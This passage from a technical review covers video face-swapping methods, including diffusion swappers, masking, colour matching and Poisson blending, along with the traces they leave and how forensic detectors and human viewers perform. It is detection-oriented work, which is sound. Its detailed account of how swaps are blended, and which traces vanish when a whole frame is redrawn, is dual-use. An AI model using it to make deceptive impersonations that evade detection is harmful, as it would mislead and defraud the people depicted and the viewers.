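Processing the frames together already reduces flicker, but Guo and colleagues found that likeness still fell when the head turned to the side or moved quickly. In a final stage of training, the model generates complete videos, and a face-recognition network scores each frame's similarity to the source. Training gives each stretch of video a weight of roughly 1 divided by its similarity score, so a stretch scoring 0.35 counts twice as much as one scoring 0.70. This raised average similarity from 0.631 to 0.659. Variance between frames fell from 0.0041 to 0.0029, a modest drop in standard deviation from about 0.064 to 0.054.

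Guo and colleagues tested DreamID-V on 200 videos with difficult poses, expressions and obstructions. They compared it with DreamID, the image swapper that had helped to make its training data, which swaps each frame separately. DreamID-V had a lower pose error, 2.446 against 3.013. Its main advantage was video quality, which nineteen volunteers rated at 4.15 out of 5, against 3.06 for DreamID. The volunteers gave the two almost the same score for likeness, 3.85 and 3.78.

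*VFace* starts from an image diffusion model instead. For each target frame, the software calculates the noise from which the model would recreate that frame. It then starts the swap from the same noise and copies in some of the attention values that control the layout of the face. On 50 test videos, this reduced the pose error from 3.50 to 2.61, but similarity to the source fell from 0.58 to 0.53. *VFace* then combines coarse patterns from the source-guided calculation with fine patterns from the target, which brought similarity back up to 0.57.

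To reduce flicker, VFace estimates how each part of the picture moves between frames. It shifts the previous frame's attention values to match that movement and mixes a small share of them into the current frame. This lowered a measure of unnatural motion from 232.20 to 170.90. Applying the smoothing for twice as many steps made the video much worse, and even the best results flickered a little.

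### Why diffusion models can neglect identity

Diffusion networks are trained to reproduce the whole picture, but changing a person's identity affects only a small part of it. Luo and colleagues measured the effect using 64 real videos and face-swapped versions of each. Similarity to the original person varied by more than 0.75 between versions, while the average reconstruction error in the face region varied by less than 0.05. A mild blur that left the identity intact could cause as much error as a visibly different face.

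*Realistic and Efficient Face Swapping* (2024), which introduced the image model that VFace adapts, reports the same weakness and adds an identity loss. Luo and colleagues also use an identity loss in StreamingSwap, their live system. When they removed the loss, similarity to the source fell from 0.573 to 0.241, but pose error also fell, from 5.723 to 4.813. Expression and lighting errors decreased too, because the model left more of the original face in place.

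Several systems were then compared on 200 short videos, using one consumer graphics card. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how far the overall statistics of generated videos are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Type | Similarity to source | Pose error | FVD | Frames a second | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | One-shot GAN | 0.735 | 6.08 | 138 | 28.6 | 0.05 |
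| BlendFace | One-shot GAN | 0.533 | 6.22 | 131 | 16.5 | 0.28 |
| VFace | Adapted image diffusion | 0.373 | 11.26 | 252 | 0.13 | 20.7 |
| DreamID-V | Video diffusion | 0.734 | 9.34 | 231 | 1.8 | 44.9 |
| StreamingSwap | Video diffusion | 0.577 | 5.35 | 129 | 21.2 | 1.8 |

DreamID-V and VFace did worse in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. They also did worse on pose and FVD than the two GANs. Some of DreamID-V's high similarity comes from guidance, which calculates each step with and without the source's identity and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, its similarity was 0.445 and its pose error 8.50. Luo and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, so their ranking needs independent confirmation. Even so, the results suggest that a newer type of model doesn't always make a better swap. StreamingSwap's delay of 1.8 seconds would be noticeable in a live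 call.

### What the scores miss

The same model can score very differently in different papers. DreamID-V's FVD was 2.243 in its developers' test and 231 in Luo and colagues' test, mainly because the calculations used different scales. Whether a method appears to work can also depend on the measure. On the 50 videos, VFace improved on its underlying image model by 22% when measured by a version of FVD that gives more weight to motion, but by less than 1% when measured by ordinary FVD.

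Identity scores have a different weakness. Developers often train a swapper to score well on one face-recognition network and then grade it with the same network or a similar one. Luo and colleagues show examples in which a swap with a higher similarity score looks less realistic, or has the wrong lighting or head angle. A person who knows the source may also notice a wrong smile or way of moving that the embedding doesn't record.

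An average score can hide a brief failure. If a ten-second clip has a similarity of 0.70 except for half a second at 0.10, its average is still 0.67, although a viewer may notice the wrong face at once. Averaging can also hide small features. Petrov and colleagues point out that vivid eyes and sharp teeth barely affect structural similarity because they cover so little of the face. None of these scores measures how often a swap deceives someone who isn't expecting one.

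### Requirements and typical faults

| | Encoder with two decoders | One-shot GAN | Diffusion for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the source | Typically thousands | One | One |
| New training for each pair | Yes | No | No |
| Computing in the tests above | About three hours of training for a 96-pixel face | 17 to 29 frames a second | From 8 seconds a frame to 21 frames a second |
| Typical faults | Smoothed skin, poor lighting, expressions missing from the source's pictures | Flicker, identity leakage | Changed lighting or pose, smoothed skin, drift over time |

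Developers of the newer systems do the computationally intensive training in advance. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 hours of video just to train the generator that made DreamID-V's artificial pairs. But a single photograph of the source can't show her other profile, or her teeth if her mouth is closed. The system has to fill in these details from what it learned about other people, while a DeepFaceLab model can learn them from the source's own pictures.

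Identity leakage can affect all of these designs. DreamID-V and StreamingSwap are particularly vulnerable because they receive the target's complete face as a guide to expression and lighting, and copying that face is an easy way to reduce the reconstruction error. FSGAN has a related fault. It draws only the inner face, so the swap keeps the outline of the original face. Li, Bao and colleagues also found this fault in Faceswap.

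Diffusion models still produce smooth skin, as the early encoders did. Robbins (2026) suggests several reasons in *Adaptive Identity Anchoring*. Compressing the video discards pores and fine wrinkles, and face-recognition networks ignore them, so an identity loss doesn't bring them back. Models trained on artificial videos may also learn the smoothing in those videos. These explanations are plausible, but Robbins only proposes experiments and doesn't report any.

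Drift is a gradual change in the face over a long video. A one-shot GAN that processes each frame separately doesn't use its earlier output, so errors can't build up from frame to frame. StreamingSwap generates video in short stretches and uses the end of each to guide the next, so a small mistake can carry forward. Luo and colleagues reduce this by training the model on its own imperfect output. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025) instead guides the video with selected frames that already show the source's face. Robbins suspects that DreamID-V's artificial training videos drift in the middle, where they are furthest from the two swapped frames, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

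## Masking the face and blending it into the frame

The network generates the new face as a square crop, which may include some hair or background around the features. The software then has to select which pixels of the crop to put into the frame. If the stunt double in the doorway clip raises a hand to the mouth, for example, the hand's pixels have to come from the original footage so that the hand stays in front of the new face.

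### Labelling each pixel

A segmentation network calculates how likely each pixel in the aligned crop is to show visible face. DeepFaceLab's default, TernausNet, shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, like the hourglass networks that place the landmarks. The coarse stages help it recognise a head, and the fine ones help it locate the edge of the jaw.

The network learns from pictures in which every pixel already has a correct label. FSGAN's segmentation network, for example, sorts pixels into face, hair and background. Its main training loss for each pixel is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Nirkin and colleagues report that labelling hair separately also made the face labels more accurate.

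Drawing these labels by hand is slow. For their 2017 face-swapping method, Nirkin and colleagues used software to divide video frames into regions by movement, and a person then picked the regions belonging to the face. This took about five seconds a frame and produced 9,818 labelled faces in little more than a day. They also added computer-drawn sunglasses and photographs of hands to the faces. On 507 test photographs, the trained network labelled 88.8% of pixels correctly. At that rate, a 256-by-256-pixel crop would contain more than 7,000 wrong labels, probably mostly along edges, where they do the most damage.

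Hands are hard to separate from a face because the two are so similar in colour. Voo, Jiang and Loy (2022), in *Delving into High-Quality Synthetic Face Occlusion Segmentation Datasets*, also found mistakes in CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of 30,000 labelled portraits. Some labels mark hands, microphones and food as part of the face, and a network trained on them can learn the same mistake. Voo and colleagues corrected the labels manually. They also made new training pictures by recolouring hands to match uncovered faces and then pasting them on.

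Hair causes a different problem because a strand can be narrower than a pixel. A single pixel may contain both hair and skin, so neither label is quite right.

Researchers have to decide whether to label the lenses of glasses as face or background. Voo and colleagues count see-through lenses as background. In a face swap, that rule would leave the original person's eyes behind the lenses, but counting the lenses as face would require the generator to redraw the frames and reflections. In *FaceOcc*, Yin and Chen (2022) built another collection of covered faces because existing ones had few types of obstruction and imprecise labels.

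Petrov and colleagues found that even good segmentation networks failed to produce detailed masks in some shots, so they added a tool called XSeg to DeepFaceLab. Users draw masks on a few of their own frames, and XSeg trains a network to mask the rest. A few examples can be enough because the network only has to handle one set of footage, often with the same person, lighting and microphone throughout. Petrov and colleagues say XSeg can solve almost all masking problems but give no measurements.

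DeepFaceLab uses masks both in training and in making the finished picture. During training, a mask can exclude obstructions so that the network doesn't learn them. Without one, the decoder might learn to draw blurred fingers across the source's mouth. To make the finished picture, the network generates a mask along with each new face, and the software reverses the alignment to move both into position.

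Better masks are one reason well-blended swaps look less like the source. When Nirkin and colleagues added segmentation to a basic version of their method, face-recognition software matched swaps to the source with 90.0% accuracy, down from 92.3%. It matched them to the person originally in the photograph with 69.0% accuracy, up from 64.6%, where guessing would give about 50%.

### Combining the two pictures

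The software combines the new face with the original frame pixel by pixel:

output = M × new face + (1 − M) × original frame

M is the mask's value at a given pixel. Where M is 1, the output is entirely the new face, and where M is 0, it is the original frame.

Suppose the new face has a brightness of 120 near the jaw, and the original skin has a brightness of 100. A hard mask switches from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring pixels, whereas a soft mask changes gradually:

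| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Soft mask | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Output | 120 | 116 | 112 | 108 | 104 | 100 |

The hard mask leaves a jump of 20, which may show as a line along the jaw. The soft mask spreads the difference over five steps of 4. But the two faces overlap where the mask is soft, so if the new jaw is narrower than the old one, both outlines may show faintly.

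Xu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Region-Aware Face Swapping* (2022) that hard masks tend to leave artifacts around the edges. Their system learns to produce a soft mask without hand-labelled examples. *GaussianSwap* (2026) puts an animated 3D head into the target video. It multiplies a mask of the new head by a mask of the person in the original frame, so a pixel changes only if both masks include it. The system then shrinks the combined mask slightly and blurs its edge, because a sharp or inaccurate edge would be visible.

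Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* how much the edge matters to automatic detectors. They brightened the face area in frames from 178 real videos and pasted it back, without using any generated faces. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random altered item above a random unaltered one. With a hard edge, a leading detector reached an AUC above 0.96 when the face was 10% brighter. With a blurred edge, the face had to be about 60% brighter for a similar AUC. Another detector was less sensitive to these edits. The experiment also shows that a detector can mistake ordinary photo editing for a deepfake.

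### Matching the colour

A soft edge can't hide a large difference in skin colour, so DeepFaceLab offers several ways to adjust the new face before blending. One of them, Reinhard colour transfer, matches the average and the spread of each colour channel:

new value = (old value − μ_new) × σ_target / σ_new + μ_target

Here μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures spread. If the new face has an average of 90 and a spread of 20, and the target's skin has an average of 120 and a spread of 10, a pixel of 110 becomes (110 − 90) × 10/20 + 120, or 130. Iterative distribution transfer matches the whole distribution of colours instead of only the average and spread.

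Neither calculation accounts for where the light falls. A face lit from the left can have the same average and spread as one lit from the right, so the colours may match while the shadows are on the wrong side.

### Poisson blending

Poisson blending keeps the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the new face, called gradients, but forces its border to match the target frame. Nirkin and colleagues write the problem as finding the picture f that minimises

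‖∇f − ∇(new face)‖², with f equal to the target frame wherever the mask is 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradients. The software looks for the picture whose gradients have the smallest total squared difference from those of the new face.

Suppose a row of five pixels has source values of 60, 70, 90, 80 and 60, and the target frame fixes the two ends at 100 and 140. The source's four gradients add up to 0, but the blended row's must add up to 40. Adding 10 to each gradient gives the smallest possible squared error, 4 × 10², or 400. Adding all 40 to one gradient would give 1,600.

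| | Left border | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Right border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source value | 60 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Source gradient | | +10 | +20 | −10 | −20 |
| Blended gradient | | +20 | +30 | 0 | −10 |
| Blended value | 100 | 120 | 150 | 150 | 140 |
| Amount added | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The row now meets the frame without a jump at either end, and its brightness still rises towards the middle and falls at the right. But the blending has added twice as much brightness on the right as on the left, so pixels 3 and 4 are now equal, although pixel 3 was brighter in the source. On a face, a change like this can make the light seem to come from a different direction.

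The software does the same calculation for each colour channel, so a red scarf along one side of the border can tint the cheek beside it. Dark hair can darken the cheek in the same way. If the right border were 20 instead of 140, the blended row would be 100, 90, 90, 60 and 20. In a whole picture, the correction at each point depends on the entire border, so a single stray hair has little effect, but a long dark edge can discolour much of the face.

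Dolhansky and colleagues saw a related problem when they made the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset. Poisson blending over the whole mask often averaged the two identities, so the result no longer looked like the source. The averaging probably came from skin colour and broad shading that spread in from the border, because the equation uses nothing from inside the original face. The team therefore blended only a narrow strip along the edge of the mask.

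They also found that the mask has to include the forehead. Many ready-made programs used masks that stopped at the eyebrows, which could produce "double eyebrows", where part of the original eyebrow shows just outside the mask, beside the new one.

FSGAN blends the face into the frame with a neural network trained to imitate Poisson blending while also producing realistic images. When Nirkin and colleagues removed this network, the skin colour and lighting no longer suited the scene. Adding it slightly lowered the structural similarity to the source's own pictures, from 0.54 to 0.51, but did not change a face-recognition program's measure of identity.

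### Traces of blending

Each of these steps can leave traces, although most of the traces also have innocent causes.

| Trace | Where to look | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| A change in noise or sharpness | Along the jaw, temples and hairline | Shallow focus, a phone's portrait mode, skin-smoothing filters |
| A step or tint in skin colour | Between the face and the neck or ears | Make-up, sunburn, coloured light |
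| Shadows that disagree | On the nose and cheeks, compared with the neck | Several lamps, light from a screen |
| Doubled features | Eyebrows, jaw and glasses | Motion blur, frames merged in video conversion |
| Missing or see-through parts | Fingers, microphones and hair in front of the face | Background replacement on a video call, heavy compression |

Noise differs because a camera leaves fine grain across the whole picture, while a generated face has its own pattern or almost none. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports that edits confined to a masked region often leave unusual noise there. Sharpness can differ because many generators produce small pictures. Dolhansky and colleagues pasted faces of 256 by 256 pixels into full-resolution frames. If such a face is enlarged to 600 pixels across, each generated pixel covers more than two pixels of the frame in each direction, and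 the skin may look softer than the hair beside it. The final sharpening can instead make the face crisper than its surroundings.

Lighting is most likely to reveal a swap in dark scenes. Dolhansky and colleagues found that FSGAN had trouble keeping an even skin tone in such scenes, and that a method based on the StyleGAN generator often failed to match the scene's lighting.

Errors in the mask can become visible when a hand crosses the face. If the mask includes the fingers, the new face covers them. If it leaves out too much skin around the hand, a patch of the original face shows. A soft mask edge can make the fingers partly transparent or surround them with a halo. The software calculates a new mask for every frame, so these faults may flicker as the hand moves.

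### How diffusion models change the traces

Some diffusion models leave no boundary in noise or sharpness. They usually work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns back into pixels. According to *DiffusionPrint* (2026), decoding the whole picture changes every pixel, even outside the edited region, and destroys the noise patterns that many forensic tools rely on. If the software then pastes only the edited region back into the original, the boundary returns and those tools still work.

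*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on photographs in which diffusion models had redrawn a chosen area. It scored each forensic tool by F1, which is 1 when the tool marks exactly the altered pixels and 0 when it finds none.

| Forensic tool | Edited region pasted into the original | Whole picture redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
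| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Retraining MMFusion on redrawn pictures raised its score on them from 0.13 to 0.74. However, tools retrained on pictures from one generator did badly on pictures from others. The photographs showed everyday objects and scenes, so the exact scores may not apply to face swaps, but the loss of the noise boundary should still apply.

StreamingSwap still uses a soft mask. Luo and colleagues mix the new face with the target video in compressed form, so the face and its immediate surroundings are decoded together. This should leave less of a boundary than pasting finished pixels, although they didn't test it with forensic tools.

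Diffusion models can still get the lighting wrong. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, DreamID-V had a lighting error of 0.509, about twice that of the one-shot GAN InSwapper (0.252), while StreamingSwap's was 0.242. It is therefore still worth checking a diffusion swap for mismatched light.

Faults around hands may become less common in models that receive the complete target video, such as DreamID-V and StreamingSwap. Luo and colleagues say these models preserve obstructions more faithfully than models that remove the original face and fill the gap, but don't give separate scores for covered faces. Redrawing can also introduce new faults. *DiffSwap++* (2025) shows invented glasses rims, hollow pupils and irregular chin texture in swaps from REFace, the image model that VFace adapts. These examples come from the developers of a competing system, who don't report how often the faults occur.

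## Examining a recording for signs of a swap

An examiner who suspects a face swap should first get the earliest copy of the recording and look for the original video it may have been made from. Every later step works better on a higher-quality copy, and finding the original video can settle a case in minutes, which a detector's score rarely does. The examiner then inspects the recording by eye, tests it with more than one detector, compares it with known footage of the person and reports how strong the evidence is.

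### The earliest copy and the original video

Messaging apps and social media platforms usually compress and shrink uploaded videos, which removes fine detail, including the changes in grain and sharpness that blending can leave along the jaw. A screen recording or a second upload removes even more detail. The examiner should therefore ask whoever first posted or received the file for the version on their device, store it unaltered with any signed provenance data, and work on a duplicate.

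*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on a collection of more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors reached an AUC above 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than guessing, and compressing the images could make the results much worse. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Miyachi and Uys ran the detector that their company, BitMind, sells on the same collection. Its AUC was 0.936 on the original images, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after downscaling. On images processed with face-enhancement software, its AUC rose to 0.996, although Pirogov and Artemev found that enhancement could make other detectors perform worse. An examiner shouldn't clean up a picture before testing it, because the effect on the score is hard to predict.

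The original video, called the target, shows the same body, clothes, background and movements with a different person's face. A reverse image search can sometimes find it, especially if the examiner crops out the face first. The examiner then compares the two videos frame by frame. If they match down to the folds in the clothes and differ only in the face, at least one of them is a swap, because nobody can repeat a performance that exactly. An earlier date and a sharper picture help to show which one is genuine.

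Failing to find the target footage proves very little, because it may be private or the person making the swap may have filmed it for the purpose. In a live video call, the target is whatever the caller's camera is recording at that moment.

### Inspecting by eye

It helps to watch the recording once at normal speed, then step through the moments when swaps tend to fail, such as when a hand crosses the face or the head turns to profile. Before running a detector, the examiner should write down the time of any jitter, abrupt change in colour or other fault, along with any innocent explanation for it, because a high score could influence what they think they see.

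How well people tell real faces from fakes depends heavily on which generator made the fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on still pictures. Each participant saw real photographs and fakes from one of five generators. They judged ten single pictures and ten pairs, took a short training with practice questions, and then judged new pictures. General training covered the faults of all five generators, while specific training covered only the generator whose fakes the participant saw. The table gives the average share of correct answers on single pictures.

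| Generator | Before general training | After | Before specific training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Faces from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, were the hardest to detect. Those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were the easiest, probably because they look too polished. General training made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion pictures and, in three of the five groups, led them to mistake more real photographs for fakes. Generator-specific training caused no measurable rise in these errors, but its practical value is limited because an examiner rarely knows which program made a picture. Seeing a real picture beside the fake helped with four of the five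 generators.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without further training, and accuracy had not fallen measurably in any group. The retest used the same pictures, but participants scored similarly on a set of new ones. Those who came back may have been more interested than those who did not.

All the fakes in this study were wholly generated faces, so its percentages don't apply to face swaps. Some of the cues it taught could mislead an examiner, because mismatched earrings and meaningless backgrounds are common in generated portraits, but in a swap both come from real footage and usually look right. The training study in Macdonald's *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (2026) nearly doubled people's accuracy, but it has the same limit. Generated faces can look more real than photographs of actual people, and older adults show this bias more strongly,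 according to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026).

People are also poor at spotting fake videos. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two collections, half of them fake. On clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which consists largely of face swaps, people were right 59.5% of the time. They judged 53% of the fakes to be real and 28% of the real clips to be fake. On the other collection, which includes cloned voices, they were right 63.3% of the time.

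After each answer, the website told participants whether the video was real. When they later judged the same videos again, their accuracy rose only to about 68% on both collections. They caught more fakes, but their false-alarm rate did not change measurably. Participants rated their confidence at about 77%, well above their accuracy, and on the Detection Challenge clips the more confident people were no more accurate than the others.

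People did somewhat better on video in two other studies. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and felt equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people correctly judged 80.8% of videos overall and 73.3% of the fakes. The differences probably come largely from the choice of videos. None of these studies tested trained forensic examiners with unlimited time, who may do better. But an examiner's certainty is poor evidence, and a fault at a stated time in the recording is more useful because someone else can check it.

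### How detectors work

Most detectors give a recording a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose a detector scores three fakes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real videos at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real video, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one fake and flags one real video. AUC measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real videos, but doesn't show whether its threshold is well chosen.

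**Classifiers trained on fakes.** The simplest detector is a network that learns from thousands of face crops labelled real or fake. It can use any difference between the two groups. If the training fakes are more heavily compressed than the real images or come from different cameras, the network may learn those differences and then fail on fakes from elsewhere. Xception, a widely used network of this kind, has an AUC of only 0.723 when trained on the Celeb-DF collection of face swaps and tested on the newer and more varied Celeb-DF++.

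**Methods that learn blending boundaries.** Face X-ray, published in 2020, looks for the place where two pictures meet. Its network learns to draw a map of the boundary, calculated from the blending mask M as

B = 4 × M × (1 − M)

The boundary value B is 0 where a pixel comes entirely from one picture and 1 where the two pictures contribute equally. A soft mask with values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 gives boundary values of 0, 0.64, 0.96, 0.96, 0.64 and 0. On a genuine photograph, B should be 0 everywhere. The developers could make training examples by blending real faces, so the network didn't have to learn the traces left by any particular deepfake program.

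Self-blended images use only one photograph. The software makes two copies, slightly changes the colour, sharpness or position of one, and blends them with a mask. The result shows the same person in the same pose, with almost nothing unusual except a faint boundary, so the network has to learn to find that boundary.

These methods can work on swaps from unfamiliar programs if the program pastes a face into the frame. There is less for them to detect when a diffusion model redraws the whole picture, or when downscaling has blurred away the boundary around the pasted face. They can also mistake ordinary retouching for a swap, as Yermakov and colleagues showed by brightening real faces.

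**Temporal methods.** Other detectors look for changes between frames. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (Benhama, Allili and Hamadene, 2026) tracks a face through 20 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and takes 68 measurements in each. These include the average skin colour, the difference in brightness between the two halves of the face, how far the mouth is open and the traces of compression along the jaw. A network that carries information from one frame to the next then looks for unnatural changes.

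This system scored between 91.0% and 98.0% on F1 across four collections. F1 is high when a detector catches most fakes and most of its flags are correct. An examiner can also see which measurements changed, which is harder with a network that works directly on pixels. But brightness and colour also change when a real person turns towards a lamp, and a window of 0.8 seconds is too short to show a likeness drifting over a minute.

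Some temporal detectors look for the pulse, which slightly changes the colour of the skin with every heartbeat. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports that one of them, DeepFakesON-Phys, had an AUC of 0.999 when its developers tested it on Celeb-DF's face swaps, but only 0.576 on newer videos in which software had made a face talk. Face swaps partly preserve the pulse signal from the target footage, so a visible pulse is weak evidence that a face is genuine.

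Many of the best current detectors are **fine-tuned foundation models**. They start from a large network, such as DINOv3 or CLIP, that has learned general features from a huge collection of pictures. Developers keep most of the network's weights fixed and train a small addition. This makes the detector less able to memorise the quirks of one collection of fakes.

Collins, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, tried two ways of doing this with a DINOv3 network of about 300 million weights. The lighter one changes only the numbers that rescale and shift the network's working values, about 0.03% of the total. The other, called LoRA, adds a correction to each large grid of weights and builds it by multiplying two narrow grids:

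new weights = W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. With B 64 columns wide and A 64 rows high, training has to set only about 131,000.

Collins and colleagues trained a network on pairs of frames from the same moment of the same video, one real and one manipulated. The pose, light and background are the same in both, so they can't help the network tell real from fake. The team also rewarded the network for keeping the difference between the two frames consistent throughout a video.

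### Current results

Collins and colleagues tested six existing detectors on 17 collections, preparing the faces the same way for each. The best of the six had an average AUC of 0.916. The team's own LoRA version reached 0.928 and did best on 13 of the 17, while its lighter version reached 0.920. These differences are small, and the team was comparing its own system with rivals. The results still show that a detector trained on one older collection, FaceForensics++, can work fairly well on many others.

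*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested detectors on damaged pictures. The public test used 1,000 face images, half real and half face swaps or reenactments, to which the organisers had added noise, blur, compression, colour filters and semi-transparent overlays. Teams had 24 hours to submit their scores. The organisers then ran the leading teams' programs on a private test of another 1,000 images, with one more manipulation method and two more kinds of damage.

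The winning team had an AUC of 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on the private one. Another team had the best public score, 0.923, but fell to 0.869 on the private test. The lowest public score among the 14 listed teams was 0.600. These scores may not hold for the newest swaps, because the challenge used still images and the methods in its public test included FSGAN from 2019 but no video diffusion model.

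The winner fine-tuned DINOv3 on images of many sizes. The second-placed team averaged five models. Two of those models divided each face into patches and used only the most suspicious tenth, so that large areas of normal skin couldn't hide a small fault.

High scores on a standard collection may not mean that a detector has learned much about forgery. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the network's output values, to DINOv3 without any fine-tuning of DINOv3 itself. They trained the classifier on Celeb-DF and tested it on Celeb-DF++, which contains fakes made by 22 methods. The classifier had an AUC of 79.7 out of 100, compared with 83.0 for the best specialised detector. The seven other specialised detectors scored between 67.5 and 72.3.

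Pagon and colleagues conclude that a high score on such a benchmark mainly reflects general knowledge of pictures. Their comparison somewhat overstates how well the simple classifier performs, because they tried the values from each layer of DINOv3 and reported the layer that did best on the test. The score fell to 48.3 with a layer only five steps deeper. Results also varied widely between fakes, with an AUC of 94.8 for the easiest method and 60.5 for the hardest. An examiner can therefore learn little from a benchmark average about how well a detector will work on a swap from an unknown program.

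Commercial products have a further problem with their thresholds. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 detectors on 100 difficult still images, 79 fake and 21 real. Face swaps were only some of the fakes. The five commercial products gave these results at a threshold of 0.5:

| Product | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 98.7% | 14.3% |
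| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0% |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0% |

TruthScan ranked the images better than Reality Defender, but missed almost two thirds of the fakes because its scores for them were mostly below 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more of them, perhaps with some false alarms. The false-alarm rates of zero are weak evidence because the test included only 21 real images. A product that wrongly flags 13% of real pictures would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

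Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a program that called every image in this test fake would be right 79% of the time. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model, came close to doing this, scoring 71% while flagging all 21 real images as fake. The best general-purpose model by AUC, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 0.791, behind the best free specialised detector at 0.866.

A product's accuracy can vary with the material it is tested on. Reality Defender correctly classified 85% of the images in VendorBench-100, but 93.5% of a collection of political deepfakes in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025). In the latter test, another product, Incode, wrongly flagged only 2.56% of the real items, while some others wrongly flagged a much larger share.

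Detectors had already done poorly on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that people had shared online during 2024. According to Miyachi and Uys, the AUC of leading free detectors was 45 to 50% lower on this collection than on academic ones, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. On the videos, the best free detector had an AUC of 0.63 and the best commercial one 0.79. BitMind's 2026 system scores 0.822, but when Miyachi and Uys set its threshold to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. That detection rate is more relevant than the AUC to anyone who has to act on individual videos.

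### Using more than one detector

Two detectors are most useful together when they look for different things, such as a blending boundary and changes over time. Detectors built on the same foundation model, or trained on the same datasets, may make the same mistakes. The examiner should record every result, including conflicting ones, because reporting only the highest score would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

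An examiner can check a detector's score by comparing it with scores for genuine footage. Suppose a detector gives a suspect clip a score of 0.80. The examiner runs the same detector on 20 genuine clips of similar people from the same platform, with similar lighting and compression. If most score below 0.10, the 0.80 is unusual. If six score above 0.75, the detector is probably reacting to the platform's compression or something else the clips share.

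The result also depends on which frames the detector checked. BitMind's standard setting samples about 16 frames from a video, so it could miss a swap that lasts a few seconds in a long recording. Testing short sections separately avoids this, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Comparing with known footage of the person

Identity-based methods check whether the face in a recording consistently matches the person it is supposed to show. The software calculates an identity embedding for each frame and compares it with embeddings from genuine footage. In a swap, the embeddings may be slightly too far from the real person's throughout, or the resemblance may vary as the head turns. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) applies the idea to identity checks, where a company already has a photograph of the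 customer.

A match with the named person doesn't show that the recording is genuine, because a good swap, such as one made with FaceShifter, is designed to match. Small differences in the embedding can come from age, make-up or an unusual camera angle rather than a swap, so the comparison footage should be as close as possible to the suspect recording in date, angle and quality.

The ears, neck, hands and build may be more useful, because they still belong to the person in the target footage. If the suspect recording clearly shows an attached earlobe, and genuine photographs show the named person with free earlobes, the face and the ear probably come from different people. Scars, tattoos and moles on the neck or hands can help in the same way. This check doesn't depend on which program made the swap, but it needs a clear view, and a performer who resembles the source can pass it.

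An unfamiliar way of smiling or nodding may also suggest that a recording of a well-known speaker has been faked. But such differences are hard to measure, and people also behave differently when tired, ill or reading from a script.

### What a positive result means

The chance that a flagged video is fake depends on how common fakes are among the videos checked, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It would flag 90 fake videos and 4,995 real ones, so about 1.8% of the flagged videos would be fake.

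| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
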